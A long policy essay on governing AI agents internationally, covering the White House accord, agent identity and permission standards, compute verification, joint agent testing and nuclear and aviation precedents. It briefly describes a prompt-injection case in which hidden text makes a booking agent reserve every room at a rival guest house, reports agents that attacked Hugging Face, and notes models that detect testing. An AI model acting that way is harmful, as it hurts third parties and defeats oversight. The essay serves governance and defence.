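On 29 September, Trump signed the one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI. Each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, and to make sure that the models do not hack into or enter other systems in unintended ways. An internal team is to check that these controls work, and an outside auditor or evaluator is to assess them. Both report to an independent committee of the company's board.

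The ban on unintended hacking is the closest these companies have come to accepting a common limit on agents. But the accord is not legally enforceable, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, and Trump called it "morally binding". Microsoft's chief executive came to the White House but did not sign. The accord also doesn't appoint a common auditor or set a single method of testing, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes. Each of the six companies could therefore hire a different auditor who looks for different things, and a bad report goes first to the company's own board.

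There has been some progress since. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that the White House task force on AI adopted its charter in October. The task force met the signatories on 3 December, and they agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. The companies will only "aim" to have their board committees meet by that date, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These dates at least make it possible to tell whether a company has broken its word, which the original page did not.

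The White House reached an accord with six companies in a day, obtaining what the Global Dialogue had no power to ask for. Other governments are not part of the accord. If one of the companies missed a deadline, a country such as Portugal might learn of it from the news, but nobody would be obliged to answer its complaint.

### Why company heads ask for rules

Four of the six signatories of the accord lead or represent companies that compete to build the most capable models, and the AI chiefs of those companies had all backed a slower pace within 48 hours of Amodei's essay, according to The New Indian Express. These signatories may need governments to solve a problem that none of them can solve alone, or they may want to shape the rules before anyone else does.

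The American Conservative takes the second view and calls the plan a cartel, because newcomers, unlike established companies, cannot afford auditors and lawyers. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* makes the same argument about ten-person start-ups, and adds that suppressing open models would push customers towards companies such as Anthropic. The economist George Stigler argued half a century ago that industries, as a rule, acquire the regulation that governs them. Anthropic is also preparing to sell shares to the public, and a reputation for responsibility may help it do so.

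The start-up argument is weak against rules that apply only to frontier models, because a ten-person firm is not going to train one. It is stronger for companies just behind the leaders and for those that give their models away.

Some of what Amodei wants would heavily burden his own company. In June he called for compulsory outside testing and a government agency able to block or withdraw dangerous models, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a cold war playbook*. Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* reports that Amodei also opposes a broad federal law that would override the states' AI laws. A company that wanted only light regulation would have reason to welcome such a law. These positions are more consistent with a real need for coordination than with a plan to escape control.

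Other requests fit both explanations. Companies would need an exemption from competition law to agree on a safe pace, and a cartel would want the same exemption. Under the accord, the signatories will meet regularly to develop standards that may later become law, which gives them a large part in writing their own rules whatever their motives. Governments can accept the companies' evidence without deciding whether the companies are sincere, and still leave it to people with no stake in the industry to set the thresholds, choose the auditors and decide on any exemption.

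### Control over companies or over technology

AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights organisation in Berlin, thinks the call for global rules addresses the wrong problem. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, was responding to a declaration led by Finland and Norway that asked UN members to consider a global AI institution. In a report on the Swiss site cash.ch, he said politicians overlook that society is losing control over the companies that make the technology, not over the technology itself. A worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate while the companies carried on. He wants the EU and the United States to enforce the laws they already have, including those against hacking, and to hold developers liable. He thinks the threat of prison for executives or fines in the billions would soon end the companies' irresponsible conduct.

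He is right about the timing, and the Hugging Face case supports him. The developer, the victim and the records were all within American jurisdiction, so nobody needed a treaty to investigate. Enforcing existing law would also give companies a reason to cooperate with outside evaluators.

But if the United States punished its developers for careless testing, a Chinese company could still test carelessly, and its agents could still reach a guest house in Lisbon. The EU can set conditions for products sold in its market, but an agent can do damage in a country where nobody has sold it. These gaps are a reason to add international rules to national enforcement, but they don't justify postponing enforcement until those rules exist. Spielkamp's remedy also works only if there is a company to punish, and some agents may have no company able to stop them.

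### Models that anyone can download

A developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone with suitable computers can run and alter the model. The developer of a closed model can monitor its use, suspend accounts or withdraw it, but a developer can do none of this once the weights are public. The UN Panel rates an open-weight developer's ability to prevent misuse as "almost none", because users can retrain the model and remove its safeguards. The Panel also calls the efforts of closed-model developers to do so "currently insufficient".

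If whoever attacked the guest house had used an agent built on a downloaded model and running on their own machines, the developer would have no logs to hand over. METR could spend a year inside the developer's offices without learning that the attack had happened. Even if the developer discovered the weakness and published a corrected version, the attacker could keep using the old one. Any plan that relies on a few companies therefore covers only the models those companies still control, and it delays the problem only as long as open models remain less capable than the closed ones that cause concern.

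Banning open models would seriously harm many of the countries the UN is meant to serve. They can adapt an open-weight model to their own languages and keep sensitive data at home, and no foreign company can cut them off. A ban would make them more dependent on the companies whose power the UN worries about. To work, it would also need the agreement of every country with a capable developer, because a model released in one country can be downloaded in any other.

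That leaves the period before release, when the developer still has the only copy and outsiders can test what the model does with its safeguards removed. After release, governments can turn to the companies that rent out computing power, because running a thousand agents at once takes far more of it than downloading one model. The three largest cloud providers reportedly hold over 60% of the world market. Providers could check who is renting large numbers of machines, but they would need a way to recognise an agent and trace it to whoever is running it.

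## Setting technical standards for agents

Websites and cloud providers have no common way to recognise an AI agent or trace it to the person it works for. A developer can solve this for its own agents, but companies whose agents deal with each other need shared technical standards for proving what an agent is and whom it acts for, limiting what it may do, recording what it did, and stopping it. According to *A Trust and Authentication Framework for Cross-Domain Agent-to-Agent Communications* by Liu (2026) of Huawei, current systems lack a common baseline for this once an agent moves from one company's systems to another's.

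### One booking, two countries

Suppose the woman in Nairobi sends her agent to reserve a room at the guest house in Lisbon, which uses an agent from a different company to take bookings.

Her agent first has to identify itself to the guest house's system. It can present a certificate, a digital document in which an issuer confirms that a cryptographic key belongs to that agent. The agent signs its request with the key, and the system in Lisbon checks the signature against the certificate. Both companies must use the same format, and the guest house must trust an issuer it may never have heard of. The request also has to show that the agent is acting for a real customer, preferably without revealing more about her than the guest house needs.

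The guest house then needs to know what the customer has allowed. Many websites handle permissions with OAuth, a standard that lets an app read a user's calendar, for example, without learning the user's password. The user approves the request, and the app receives a token, a piece of data that gives it access to certain functions for a limited time. A booking agent would need a token with finer limits, such as one room, four nights and 400 euros. If hidden text told the agent to reserve every room at a rival guest house, the rival's system could refuse all but one because the token covered only one room. A permission standard could therefore have prevented the harm in the Lisbon case if the rival's system had checked the token.

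Her bank in Kenya also needs evidence that she approved the payment. If something goes wrong, investigators will need records from both countries. Her agent's log might show that the agent read a hidden instruction at 14:02, and the guest house's log might show that a request for twelve rooms arrived at 14:03. A shared transaction number would let the authorities match the two entries. Somebody would also have to decide how long each company keeps its log and who may read it, because the logs describe a private person's travel, emails and payments.

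Stopping the agent is the hardest part. A token that lasts an hour may keep working for up to an hour after the woman changes her mind, unless the guest house's system checks with the issuer before every step. Her agent may also have passed the payment to a second agent, which has its own token. In July 2026 engineers at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's basic standards, discussed a traveller who wants to "cancel the hotel, keep the flight". The IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026) record one participant saying that starting an agent's session is easy but revoking it is hard, especially if the agent is no longer available.

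None of these standards would stop an attacker who runs a downloaded model and leaves out the identification. The guest house could refuse unidentified agents, but it would also turn away honest customers whose agents come from small developers without a recognised certificate. Whoever decides which certificate issuers to recognise therefore has some control over who can do business.

### Protocols in use and standards in draft

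Companies have developed their own protocols for agents without waiting for the standards bodies. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools and data, in 2024. Google followed in 2025 with Agent2Agent (A2A), which connects agents to each other. Both protocols now belong to projects at the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source software. The protocols still have gaps. MCP's *Agents Charter* acknowledges that developers mostly rely on ad hoc conventions when one agent delegates work to another or needs to find out what another can do.

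Anyone can take part in the IETF, where engineers speak for themselves rather than for governments. In a non-binding show of hands at the July meeting, 154 people to 51 favoured forming a working group on agent communication, but 124 to 38 rejected its proposed scope. While 137 were willing to write or review documents, only 42 were willing to implement the resulting protocols. These numbers come from draft minutes, which a co-chair compiled with an AI agent. One participant asked why the people behind MCP and A2A, which already work at scale, would rebuild them on a new IETF foundation.

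The IETF has made more progress on identity. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo et al., 2026) proposes using OAuth and other existing standards to identify agents and authorise their actions. Its authors include engineers from OpenAI, Amazon Web Services and Okta, and an IETF working group has since taken over the text. But such credentials identify an agent only while it runs. At the July meeting, Naveed Ihsanullah asked whether anyone was working on a lasting record of who is responsible for an agent. Without one, the Portuguese authorities could have a perfect log and still not know whom to question.

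NIST, the American standards institute, launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026. Comments were due by 9 March on agent security and by 2 April on identity and authorisation, according to the National Law Review's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026). The law firm Pillsbury notes that the identity project may lead to a demonstration of how companies can apply existing standards to agents. The United States may reject global governance of AI, but the initiative also aims to secure American leadership in international standards bodies, according to the blogger shiwani42 in *Who Is That Agent?*.

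The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) bring together national standards bodies and are not part of the UN. Their joint standard on managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, appeared in December 2023. A company can be certified as following the standard's procedures for managing risk, but those procedures do not cover how a booking system in Lisbon should read a permission issued in Nairobi.

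The ITU's work is broader, but most of it is unfinished. Its security group had 25 work items on agents by June 2026, 17 of them new, and had approved none, according to ITU-T Study Group 17's *LS update of SG17 on Agentic AI* (2026). One text, on security requirements for AI systems in general, had reached the stage at which the ITU consults member states before approval. Another item would tie an agent's identity to a signed statement of what its operator intends it to do. The group also asked the IETF to work with it on a common way to identify agents and people, and to list where the two bodies' projects overlap.

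On 9 July the ITU launched a focus group on trust and identity for humans and agents, which is scheduled to meet in Paris in November and in Geneva in January 2027 (ITU, 2026). The group plans to cover much of what the Lisbon booking would need, including delegation, human oversight, withdrawing trust from an agent, and how agents can fit in with payment schemes from companies such as Visa and Mastercard. However, its terms of reference exclude both "Agentic AI protocols" and "AI governance". The focus group can study what a standard should achieve, but the security group would still have to write one.

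| Need | Tools that exist | Work under way in 2026 | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying an agent and its user | Certificates for websites and software | IETF draft, ITU items, NIST project | Trusted issuers across borders, and a lasting record of the owner |
| Limiting permissions | OAuth tokens | IETF draft, NIST project | A common format for limits such as one room and 400 euros |
| Recording actions | Each company's own logs | ITU items on accountability | Matching logs from different companies |
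| Stopping an agent | Tokens that expire | ITU focus group's plans on revocation | Reaching every agent in a chain |

### How a voluntary standard becomes binding

Technical standards published by the ITU or the IETF are voluntary, but they can become compulsory in several ways, most obviously through law. A legislature can require companies to meet a named standard. It can also give companies that meet a standard an easier way to prove they comply with a broader rule, as the EU's AI Act does with recognised European standards.

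Trade law also gives governments a reason to care about the standards that the ITU, ISO and IEC publish. Members of the World Trade Organization must generally base their technical regulations for goods on relevant international standards where these exist. It is less clear that this duty covers AI agents, which companies usually supply as online services rather than as goods.

Governments can use procurement to set standards without passing a new law. If a health ministry buys only agents that keep a certain kind of log, developers who want the contract will add one, and may then find it cheaper to give every customer the same product. Pillsbury says NIST's frameworks are not binding but often influence procurement and what supervisors expect of companies. Insurers could have a similar effect by charging more to cover a hotel that accepts agents it cannot identify.

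Market share can establish a standard more effectively than any of these. Card companies already require shops to follow a private security standard, and shops that refuse risk penalties or losing the ability to accept cards. If Visa and Mastercard accepted payments only from agents with a certain type of permission, most agents that shop online would soon have it, regardless of what the General Assembly recommended.

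### China at the ITU

An ITU study group already has a standard on agents, *Requirements and evaluation methods of artificial intelligence agents* (2025), which has been in force since March 2025 and covers how to assess abilities such as memory and planning. The group then took up the problem of getting agents from different makers to work together. Two Chinese institutes, the state-backed China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) and the Nanjing Research Institute of Next-generation Artificial Intelligence, suggested the work in *Proposed new work item on Technical Requirements for AI Agent Interoperability* (2025). The ITU's *Technical Requirements for AI Agent Interoperability* (2025) lists four supporting members, all Chinese companies: Ant Group, Huawei, Alibaba and ZTE.

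The ITU originally planned to finish the text by December 2027. By August 2026 the text had a new title and the number F.748.93 (Management Company Elixir, *Proposed reply to SG21 liaison statement on Recommendation ITU-T F.748.93*, 2026), though having a number does not prove that it was approved. In June 2026, Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and China Mobile asked a third study group to work on communication between agents in mobile networks (*Proposal to initiate a new work item*, 2026).

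Arnaud Taddei, who chairs the ITU's security group, has complained that Western executives no longer know what the ITU is, while his Chinese colleagues "have planned it, they have organized themselves". Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* that China's CAICT also leads the ITU's effort to build a common testing system for AI models. This matters because whoever writes the first draft chooses the definitions, and delegates who arrive later have to argue for changing them.

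Western companies and governments also take part, however. Taddei works for Broadcom, an American company, and Thales and the French government back the new focus group alongside Huawei and China Mobile. The ITU's secretary-general, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, is American and was Washington's preferred candidate when member states re-elected her on 12 November, according to Neenan's *Bogdan-Martin Re-Elected to Lead ITU* (2026). The United States and China both won seats on the ITU's governing council four days later, as Business News This Week's *ITU elects members of ITU Council and Radio Regulations Board* (2026) reports. But a secretary-general does not draft technical standards, and the West seems to have too few engineers in the study groups, at least on interoperability.

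Chinese companies do not rely on the ITU alone. Five of the eight people named as presenting the case for the IETF's new group in July worked for Huawei, China Mobile or Alibaba. An Alibaba engineer also said there that her company was deploying MCP, the protocol Anthropic created. These companies are sensibly taking part wherever a standard might succeed, which makes the contest look less like one between a Chinese ITU and Western internet standards bodies.

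### Writing standards or approving them

Some officials think governments can still make progress through standards bodies. Stokel-Walker reports that Tomas Lamanauskas, the ITU's deputy secretary-general, considers binding global frameworks for AI essentially unachievable in the current political climate, and that his colleague Bilel Jamoussi calls international standards the most practical entry point for cooperation. Technical choices settle political questions. For example, a regulator can require companies to set a spending limit if the standard permission has a field for one, but without that field, Portugal's rule on payments will be hard to apply.

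The Next Web (2026) is more sceptical of the focus group, because the ITU cannot enforce its standards and companies will have set de facto standards by the time the group recommends anything. MCP and A2A suggest that companies have already done this for connections between agents. Standards for revocation and lasting ownership are less settled, so a UN agency's effort is better spent on those.

The ITU's record in setting computing standards is mixed. In the 1980s it published an email standard, X.400, but most of the world adopted a simpler system built by internet engineers. Another ITU standard from that decade, X.509, became the basis for the certificates that web browsers use to check secure sites. It succeeded because software makers adopted it and the IETF wrote detailed rules for using it on the internet. The new focus group may study how to adapt X.509 to agents, which looks more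 promising than developing a rival to MCP.

The International Civil Aviation Organization, also a UN agency, offers another model. It sets the standard for electronic passports, so a border officer in Lisbon can check the digital signature on a Kenyan one. A UN body can lead there because governments issue passports and want other countries to accept them. Companies will issue most credentials for agents, but governments register businesses and confirm people's identities. A common way to recognise those records abroad could help a small Kenyan developer show who is responsible for its agent without depending on a few American companies to vouch for it.

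Member states have given the ITU some backing for such work. In November, 179 of them took part in a conference in Doha that agreed to promote "the secure and interoperable use of AI technologies" and support international AI standards, according to IT-Online's *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (2026). They agree less about the ITU's authority over the internet. Before the conference, the Internet Society, a non-profit that supports the IETF, opposed proposals to extend that authority. CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards* notes that the closing announcement did not explain how delegates had resolved the dispute. An attempt by the ITU to take over agent protocols would reopen that dispute.

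The UN will mostly ratify protocols that companies and internet engineers have built. It has a better chance of leading on requirements, such as that an agent which spends money must carry a permission its user can withdraw, and that a responsible owner must remain identifiable after the agent stops running. The ITU could bring poorer countries into that discussion and ask the IETF to supply the engineering. Even under a good standard, a signature can show that a log came from a particular company and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the company recorded everything its agent did.

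## Testing agents and verifying compliance

Signed logs are therefore not enough for verification, which means checking, without relying on a party's word, that it keeps to what it agreed. How hard that is depends on the rule. Portugal's rule on payments would be fairly easy to verify. An inspector could subscribe to an AI travel agent, set up a website for an invented guest house, hide an instruction in the listing and watch whether the agent asked before it paid. The inspector would have to repeat the test after each update, but any consumer authority could afford that, and the company wouldn't have to let anyone in.

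Rules about what developers may build, or run on their own premises, are much harder to verify. Neither the United States nor China could safely accept such rules without being able to check that the other was complying.

### From a threshold to a breach

Suppose governments agreed that no one may run an agent that can break into a well-defended network on its own until outsiders have tested the controls on the agent. A verifying body would have to define that ability, find the systems that have it, gain access to them, test them, report the results and act on any violation of the agreement.

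The definition is a capability threshold, a level of ability that triggers a duty. Testers need a measurable version of "able to break in", such as solving a given share of set hacking tasks within a day. A tester can assess a chatbot by questioning it and marking the answers, but an agent's ability also depends on its tools, permissions and how long it may work. Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, therefore calls for evaluators to record the set-up as well as the score. A threshold for agents has to specify the set-up too, and a company that adds a tool after the test may cross the threshold without changing the model.

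Regulators often use computing power as a rough substitute for test results, because they can measure it before a model is tested. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight treaty proposals. The four that specify a limit would ban training above levels ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations, a thousandfold difference.

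Limits on the computing power used to train a model are poorly suited to agents. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that retraining a finished model for a new purpose typically takes less than 1% of the original computing power. A model can also perform better by using more computing power while it runs, which a limit on training doesn't count. The EU, the United Kingdom and the United States all lack an independent technical way to check the figures that companies report.

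The systems are hard to find because developers use agents internally before releasing them, as OpenAI was doing when its agents attacked Hugging Face. The Singapore document lists secure ways of informing authorities about such internal use among its research priorities, so a finished method is unlikely soon.

Once the verifying body has found a system, its testers need the agent's tools, a version of the agent with reduced safeguards, and the logs and computing power that the Portuguese authorities lacked. They also have to account for models that can detect when they are being tested.

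Publishing a full account of how an agent broke into a test network would help other governments check the finding but also help attackers. The Canadian AI safety institute recommends that evaluators explain their aims and methods while withholding sensitive material, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

The last step is the least developed. The rules have to specify in advance how many successes put an agent over the threshold, since it might break in on only three attempts out of a hundred. They should also set out what happens when a company refuses to cooperate. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that nuclear inspectors can presume a violation from a refusal, and that an AI agreement could make refusal itself a breach. Even after a proven breach, shutting down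 one data centre would not stop copies of the agent running elsewhere.

### What outsiders can check

Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to verify compliance with AI agreements. The table groups the main ones and rates their readiness based on Ansari and on Baker and colleagues.

| Method | What it can detect | What it misses | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking chips from the factory | New chips that do not arrive where they should | Older chips that nobody declared, and what any chip is doing | Trade data usable now; registries and location checks fairly close |
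| Searching for data centres by satellite or power use | Large sites | Small sites, and what the machines inside are for | Usable now for large sites |
| Inspectors on site | The number and type of chips, and signs of tampering | What happens between visits, and what the software does | Usable now |
| Network taps, power sensors and secure logs | Work that does not match what the developer declared | Small jobs, and anything the devices do not record | Needs research and trials |
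| Meters built into chips | How much work each chip has done | Older chips without meters | Years away |
| Evaluators with access to the model | Dangerous abilities and weak controls in the set-up they test | Other set-ups, and models they have not been told about | In use by agreement; methods for agents immature |
| Whistleblowers and staff interviews | Hidden projects and false declarations | Whatever staff do not know or will not reveal | Usable now, but with uncertain results |

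Satellites find big data centres mainly by their cooling equipment. A site with computing power equal to 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips uses about 10 megawatts and needs an array of cooling towers that looks out of place on a fairly small building. The coolers for 1,000 chips resemble those on a hospital or supermarket. A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre container with no distinctive equipment outside. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a classifier for satellite images that recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. This is one small study, and intelligence agencies can probably do better.

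An H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second, and perhaps 40% of that in practice. At that rate, 10,000 of them would reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations in roughly 29 days. A thousand would take less than ten months, at a site that satellites would probably miss, and would reach the strictest proposed treaty limit, 10²⁴, in about a month. Running a finished agent takes far less computing power than training the model behind it, so a search for large buildings would reveal very little about where agents are running.

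Tracking the chips themselves is more promising, as Scher and Thiergart argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced chips, three companies make the high-speed memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. A verifying body could count chips as they left a handful of factories. It could then check roughly where they were by sending them coded messages from several dozen servers and timing the replies, since no signal travels faster than light. Ansari cites an estimate that doing these location checks with software would cost less than a million dollars over several years.

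Chips already in circulation are the weak point in verification. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but had located data centres containing only 15% of the total. They think investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for, enough for a hundred clusters of 10,000 chips. Factory counts will also become less useful if China builds its own supply chain.

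### Keeping accounts of computing power

A verifier can know where the chips are without knowing what they are being used for. Baker and colleagues say the verifier has to check both that the work a developer declares is genuine and follows the rules, and that the developer has not left anything out.

The verifier can check declared work by rerunning a sample of it on a small cluster that both sides trust and seeing whether the results match. It can look for undeclared work by comparing the chip time available with the chip time declared. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 chips for 30 days, or 300,000 chip-days. It declares 200,000 for training a model and 85,000 for serving customers. The remaining 15,000 are equivalent to 500 chips working all month, and they might be idle time or a secret project. If the sensors have a 5% margin of error, their readings could be off by 15,000 chip-days,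 so the verifier cannot tell whether anything is missing.

Accounting of this kind suits the projects that Baker and colleagues had in mind, which use thousands of chips for several months, but it is much less suited to agents. A few agents that attacked a network over a weekend would use a tiny fraction of a large data centre's capacity, so the accounts would probably show no discrepancy. Software can distinguish AI training from other work with 95% accuracy on cooperative cloud systems, according to Ansari, but nobody has systematically tested it against users who try to disguise their work. Power use may also be much the same whether an agent is booking hotels or attacking their computer systems.

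Records of outside connections would be more useful here. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) outlines a "Secure Gateway Device", so far only a schematic design, that would capture traffic between a data centre and the outside world in a form that both the developer and the verifier could trust. If an agent in the data centre broke into another company's systems, it would have to send traffic through that connection. The record could not prevent the attack, and somebody would still have to spot it among the ordinary traffic, but the developer would find it harder to leave the attack out of its own account.

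Chips could also carry their own meters. Ansari cites an estimate that developing them would take 18 months to four years, and installing them in enough data centres another four. If the work began now, the meters would be in wide use between 2032 and 2034. He concludes that the tools an international treaty needs most are also the least mature. Baker and colleagues are somewhat more hopeful. They found plausible ways around every obstacle they identified, and they suggest fitting monitoring devices to existing chips, though they accept that the devices would be easy to evade until researchers make substantial progress. Their working paper had not been formally peer reviewed.

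A treaty could make up for weak verification technology with stricter rules. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) proposes a technical body with on-site inspectors. If that body could not establish what a set of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch them off, and inspectors would confirm that they stayed off. This would work with today's tools, but it is hard to imagine the American or Chinese government agreeing to it for its leading companies, because the draft would require monitoring of any cluster larger than about 16 H100s.

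### What the national institutes already do

Several governments have set up institutes to test advanced AI. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models before and after release by agreement with developers, but cannot compel them to cooperate. Most of the other institutes also focus on measuring what AI systems do rather than enforcing rules.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes was founded in 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the members agreed to concentrate on measurement and to rename the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, according to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*. The new name describes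 work that the American government can support while it rejects global governance.

The network's members published the results of its largest test of agents in July 2025, when they met in Vancouver, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). One part of the test used about 1,500 tasks and 1,200 tools to check whether agents would leak sensitive information or help with fraud. The institutes ran it in nine languages, including Kiswahili, and Kenya and France supplied some of the tasks.

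UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* found that the tested agents passed about 40% of the safety tests in English and often did slightly worse in other languages. Even the best combinations of model and risk had pass rates of only 60–70%, compared with about 99% in an earlier exercise based on conversation. The two exercises used different models and topics, so the comparison only roughly indicates that a model that is safe in conversation may be less safe as an agent.

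For verification, the problems with the method matter more than the scores, because a company accused of a breach on this evidence could reasonably argue that the test was at fault. To save time, the institutes had other AI models judge the agents' behaviour. Those judges disagreed with human reviewers in 23% of cases for one model and 28% for the other, and in most languages they were too lenient. In separate hacking tests run by Britain, Australia and the EU, the agents hit software faults in the test environment on 13–40% of the tasks they failed. One model also became less accurate when testers raised a setting that makes its output more random, while the other hardly changed.

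Joint testing of agents has continued on a smaller scale. Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (January 2026) describes an exercise with South Korea on whether agents could complete common office and customer service tasks without leaking private data. UK AISI reports that the full network met in Seoul later in the year and completed its first guide to good practice for outside evaluators, and that it intends to turn to agents next. At the same time, France's institute advised testers with limited resources to begin by asking which decision a test will inform. The network mostly lacks the clear answer that a verifying body would have, because no international rule yet depends on its results.

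### The atomic energy model

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is the best-known precedent for international inspection. President Dwight Eisenhower proposed it to the General Assembly in 1953, and its statute came into force in 1957. It helps countries with peaceful nuclear technology, and in return they let it check that they are not diverting material to weapons.

At first, the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspections, called safeguards, covered only particular facilities and materials. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty widened them by requiring members without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all the nuclear material in their peaceful programmes. Each government declares what material it has and records every movement. Inspectors count and weigh the material, take samples, and check the agency's cameras and seals. A seal shows whether someone has opened a container,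 though it does not stop them from opening it. Ansari recommends the same standard for AI hardware, since making tampering visible is much easier than making it impossible.

The agency also sets a threshold of 8 kilograms of plutonium, the approximate amount at which it can no longer rule out a bomb, and it plans inspections to detect a loss of that size in time. If the figures don't match and the government cannot explain why, the agency's board can report the country to the Security Council.

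Counting plutonium works because it is scarce, hard to make and in only one place at a time. If 8 kilograms leave a store, an inventory can show the loss. A model's weights are a file that someone can copy in hours while the original stays in place, so an inventory would show nothing missing. The nuclear threshold also depends on physics, whereas the computing power needed for a given AI ability falls every year as methods improve.

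Inspectors could still count AI chips, which are physical and hard to make. But chips are more like the centrifuges that enrich uranium than like the uranium. Controlling chips can delay the creation of a dangerous model or make it visible. Once somebody has copied the model, they can run it on far fewer chips than it took to train.

The comparison with nuclear inspections is even weaker politically. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty exempts the five countries it recognises as nuclear powers from compulsory safeguards, although all five accept some inspections voluntarily. A similar exemption for AI would cover the United States and China, the two countries where inspections matter most. The UN would also have little to offer in return for inspection, because it has no frontier models to share and countries can already download good open models for free.

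Nabil's *Global AI Governance and the United Nations*, written around the time the UN set up its advisory body, adds that governments agree nuclear proliferation is dangerous but disagree about the long-term risks of AI. This argument has weakened somewhat since the attack on Hugging Face, because the American and Chinese governments now both want warning of serious incidents. But they still do not agree on how likely a catastrophe is, which would make it hard to decide what inspectors should look for.

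The IAEA's record also suggests that verification improves mostly after it has failed. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while inspectors regularly checked its declared material, and the world learned its full extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. In 1997, 40 years after its founding, the agency introduced a stronger agreement that lets inspectors look for undeclared activity. Catching a country does not necessarily stop it. The agency reported North Korea to the Security Council in 1993, but the country left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes enforcement during geopolitical tension as a weakness of such institutions, and predicts that slow diplomacy and pressure from industry will make this weakness worse for AI.

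### The aviation model

Governments agree on aviation safety standards through the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), and each government licenses its own airlines, aircraft and pilots. ICAO does not inspect airlines, but since 1999 it has audited governments. Its auditors check whether a country has the necessary laws, a regulator with real powers and enough trained inspectors, and whether it fixes the problems they find. ICAO publishes the results but cannot ground a plane. However, other countries can refuse to let a plane in, and the 1944 Chicago Convention requires countries to recognise each other's certificates only if the certificates meet the minimum standards.

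A UN audit system for AI would leave the testing of American agents to an American regulator and the testing of Chinese agents to a Chinese one. UN auditors would check whether each regulator could enter a developer's premises, see unreleased models and order changes. No foreign inspector would need to handle a company's model weights. This would also come closer to the American view that each country should make rules for its own people, although the White House accord is voluntary and would give auditors little to check.

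Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development, drew the same comparison at the February 2026 session covered by Digital Watch. She said her country makes no aircraft but must care how others build and maintain them, because millions of people pass through its airport. Most countries are in a similar position with AI agents. Kenya, for example, does not need its own laboratory to test frontier models if it can rely on tests done elsewhere and has some way to judge their quality.

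Aviation also shows the risk of a regulator relying too much on the company it supervises. The American regulator had delegated much of the 737 MAX's certification to Boeing before two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. China and the EU grounded the plane before the United States did. Several competent regulators can therefore correct one another's mistakes, which is an argument for supporting national institutes in more countries.

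The analogy with aviation has limits. A plane keeps roughly the same design for years, but a company can update an agent every week and its users can connect new tools in minutes. Agents are also harder to stop at a border than planes, because they may arrive as ordinary internet traffic. The aviation approach therefore suits agents that identifiable companies sell and maintain, which probably include most agents that will book hotel rooms. It offers much less protection against an open model that someone has downloaded, altered and run on a private server.

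Auditing each country's regulator would not be enough for a Chinese–American agreement, because neither government would accept an auditor's word that the other's regulator was honest about the most powerful systems. Under their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union sent their own inspectors to each other's bases rather than relying on a UN agency. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open how the United States and China could check each other's domestic enforcement, which may prove harder than finding AI chips.

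### A UN agency, a separate body or linked institutes

*Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) cites a survey that had counted 47 proposals for international AI institutions by 2023, long before the Finnish and Norwegian declaration. The proposals offer three main choices for verification.

A UN agency would have the strongest claim to act for everyone. Small countries would help choose its leaders and could ask it to investigate harm they lack the means to examine themselves. It could also report breaches to the Security Council. But it would need staff who can test frontier agents, and companies pay such people far more than the UN does. It would also hold secrets that many governments would like to steal. Its members would have to agree on its powers, and in November they failed to agree on a text that gave no powers to anyone. Nabil prefers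 that existing UN agencies deal with AI in their own fields and offer voluntary frameworks. That would suit health or aviation, but no existing agency has the expertise to inspect a frontier developer.

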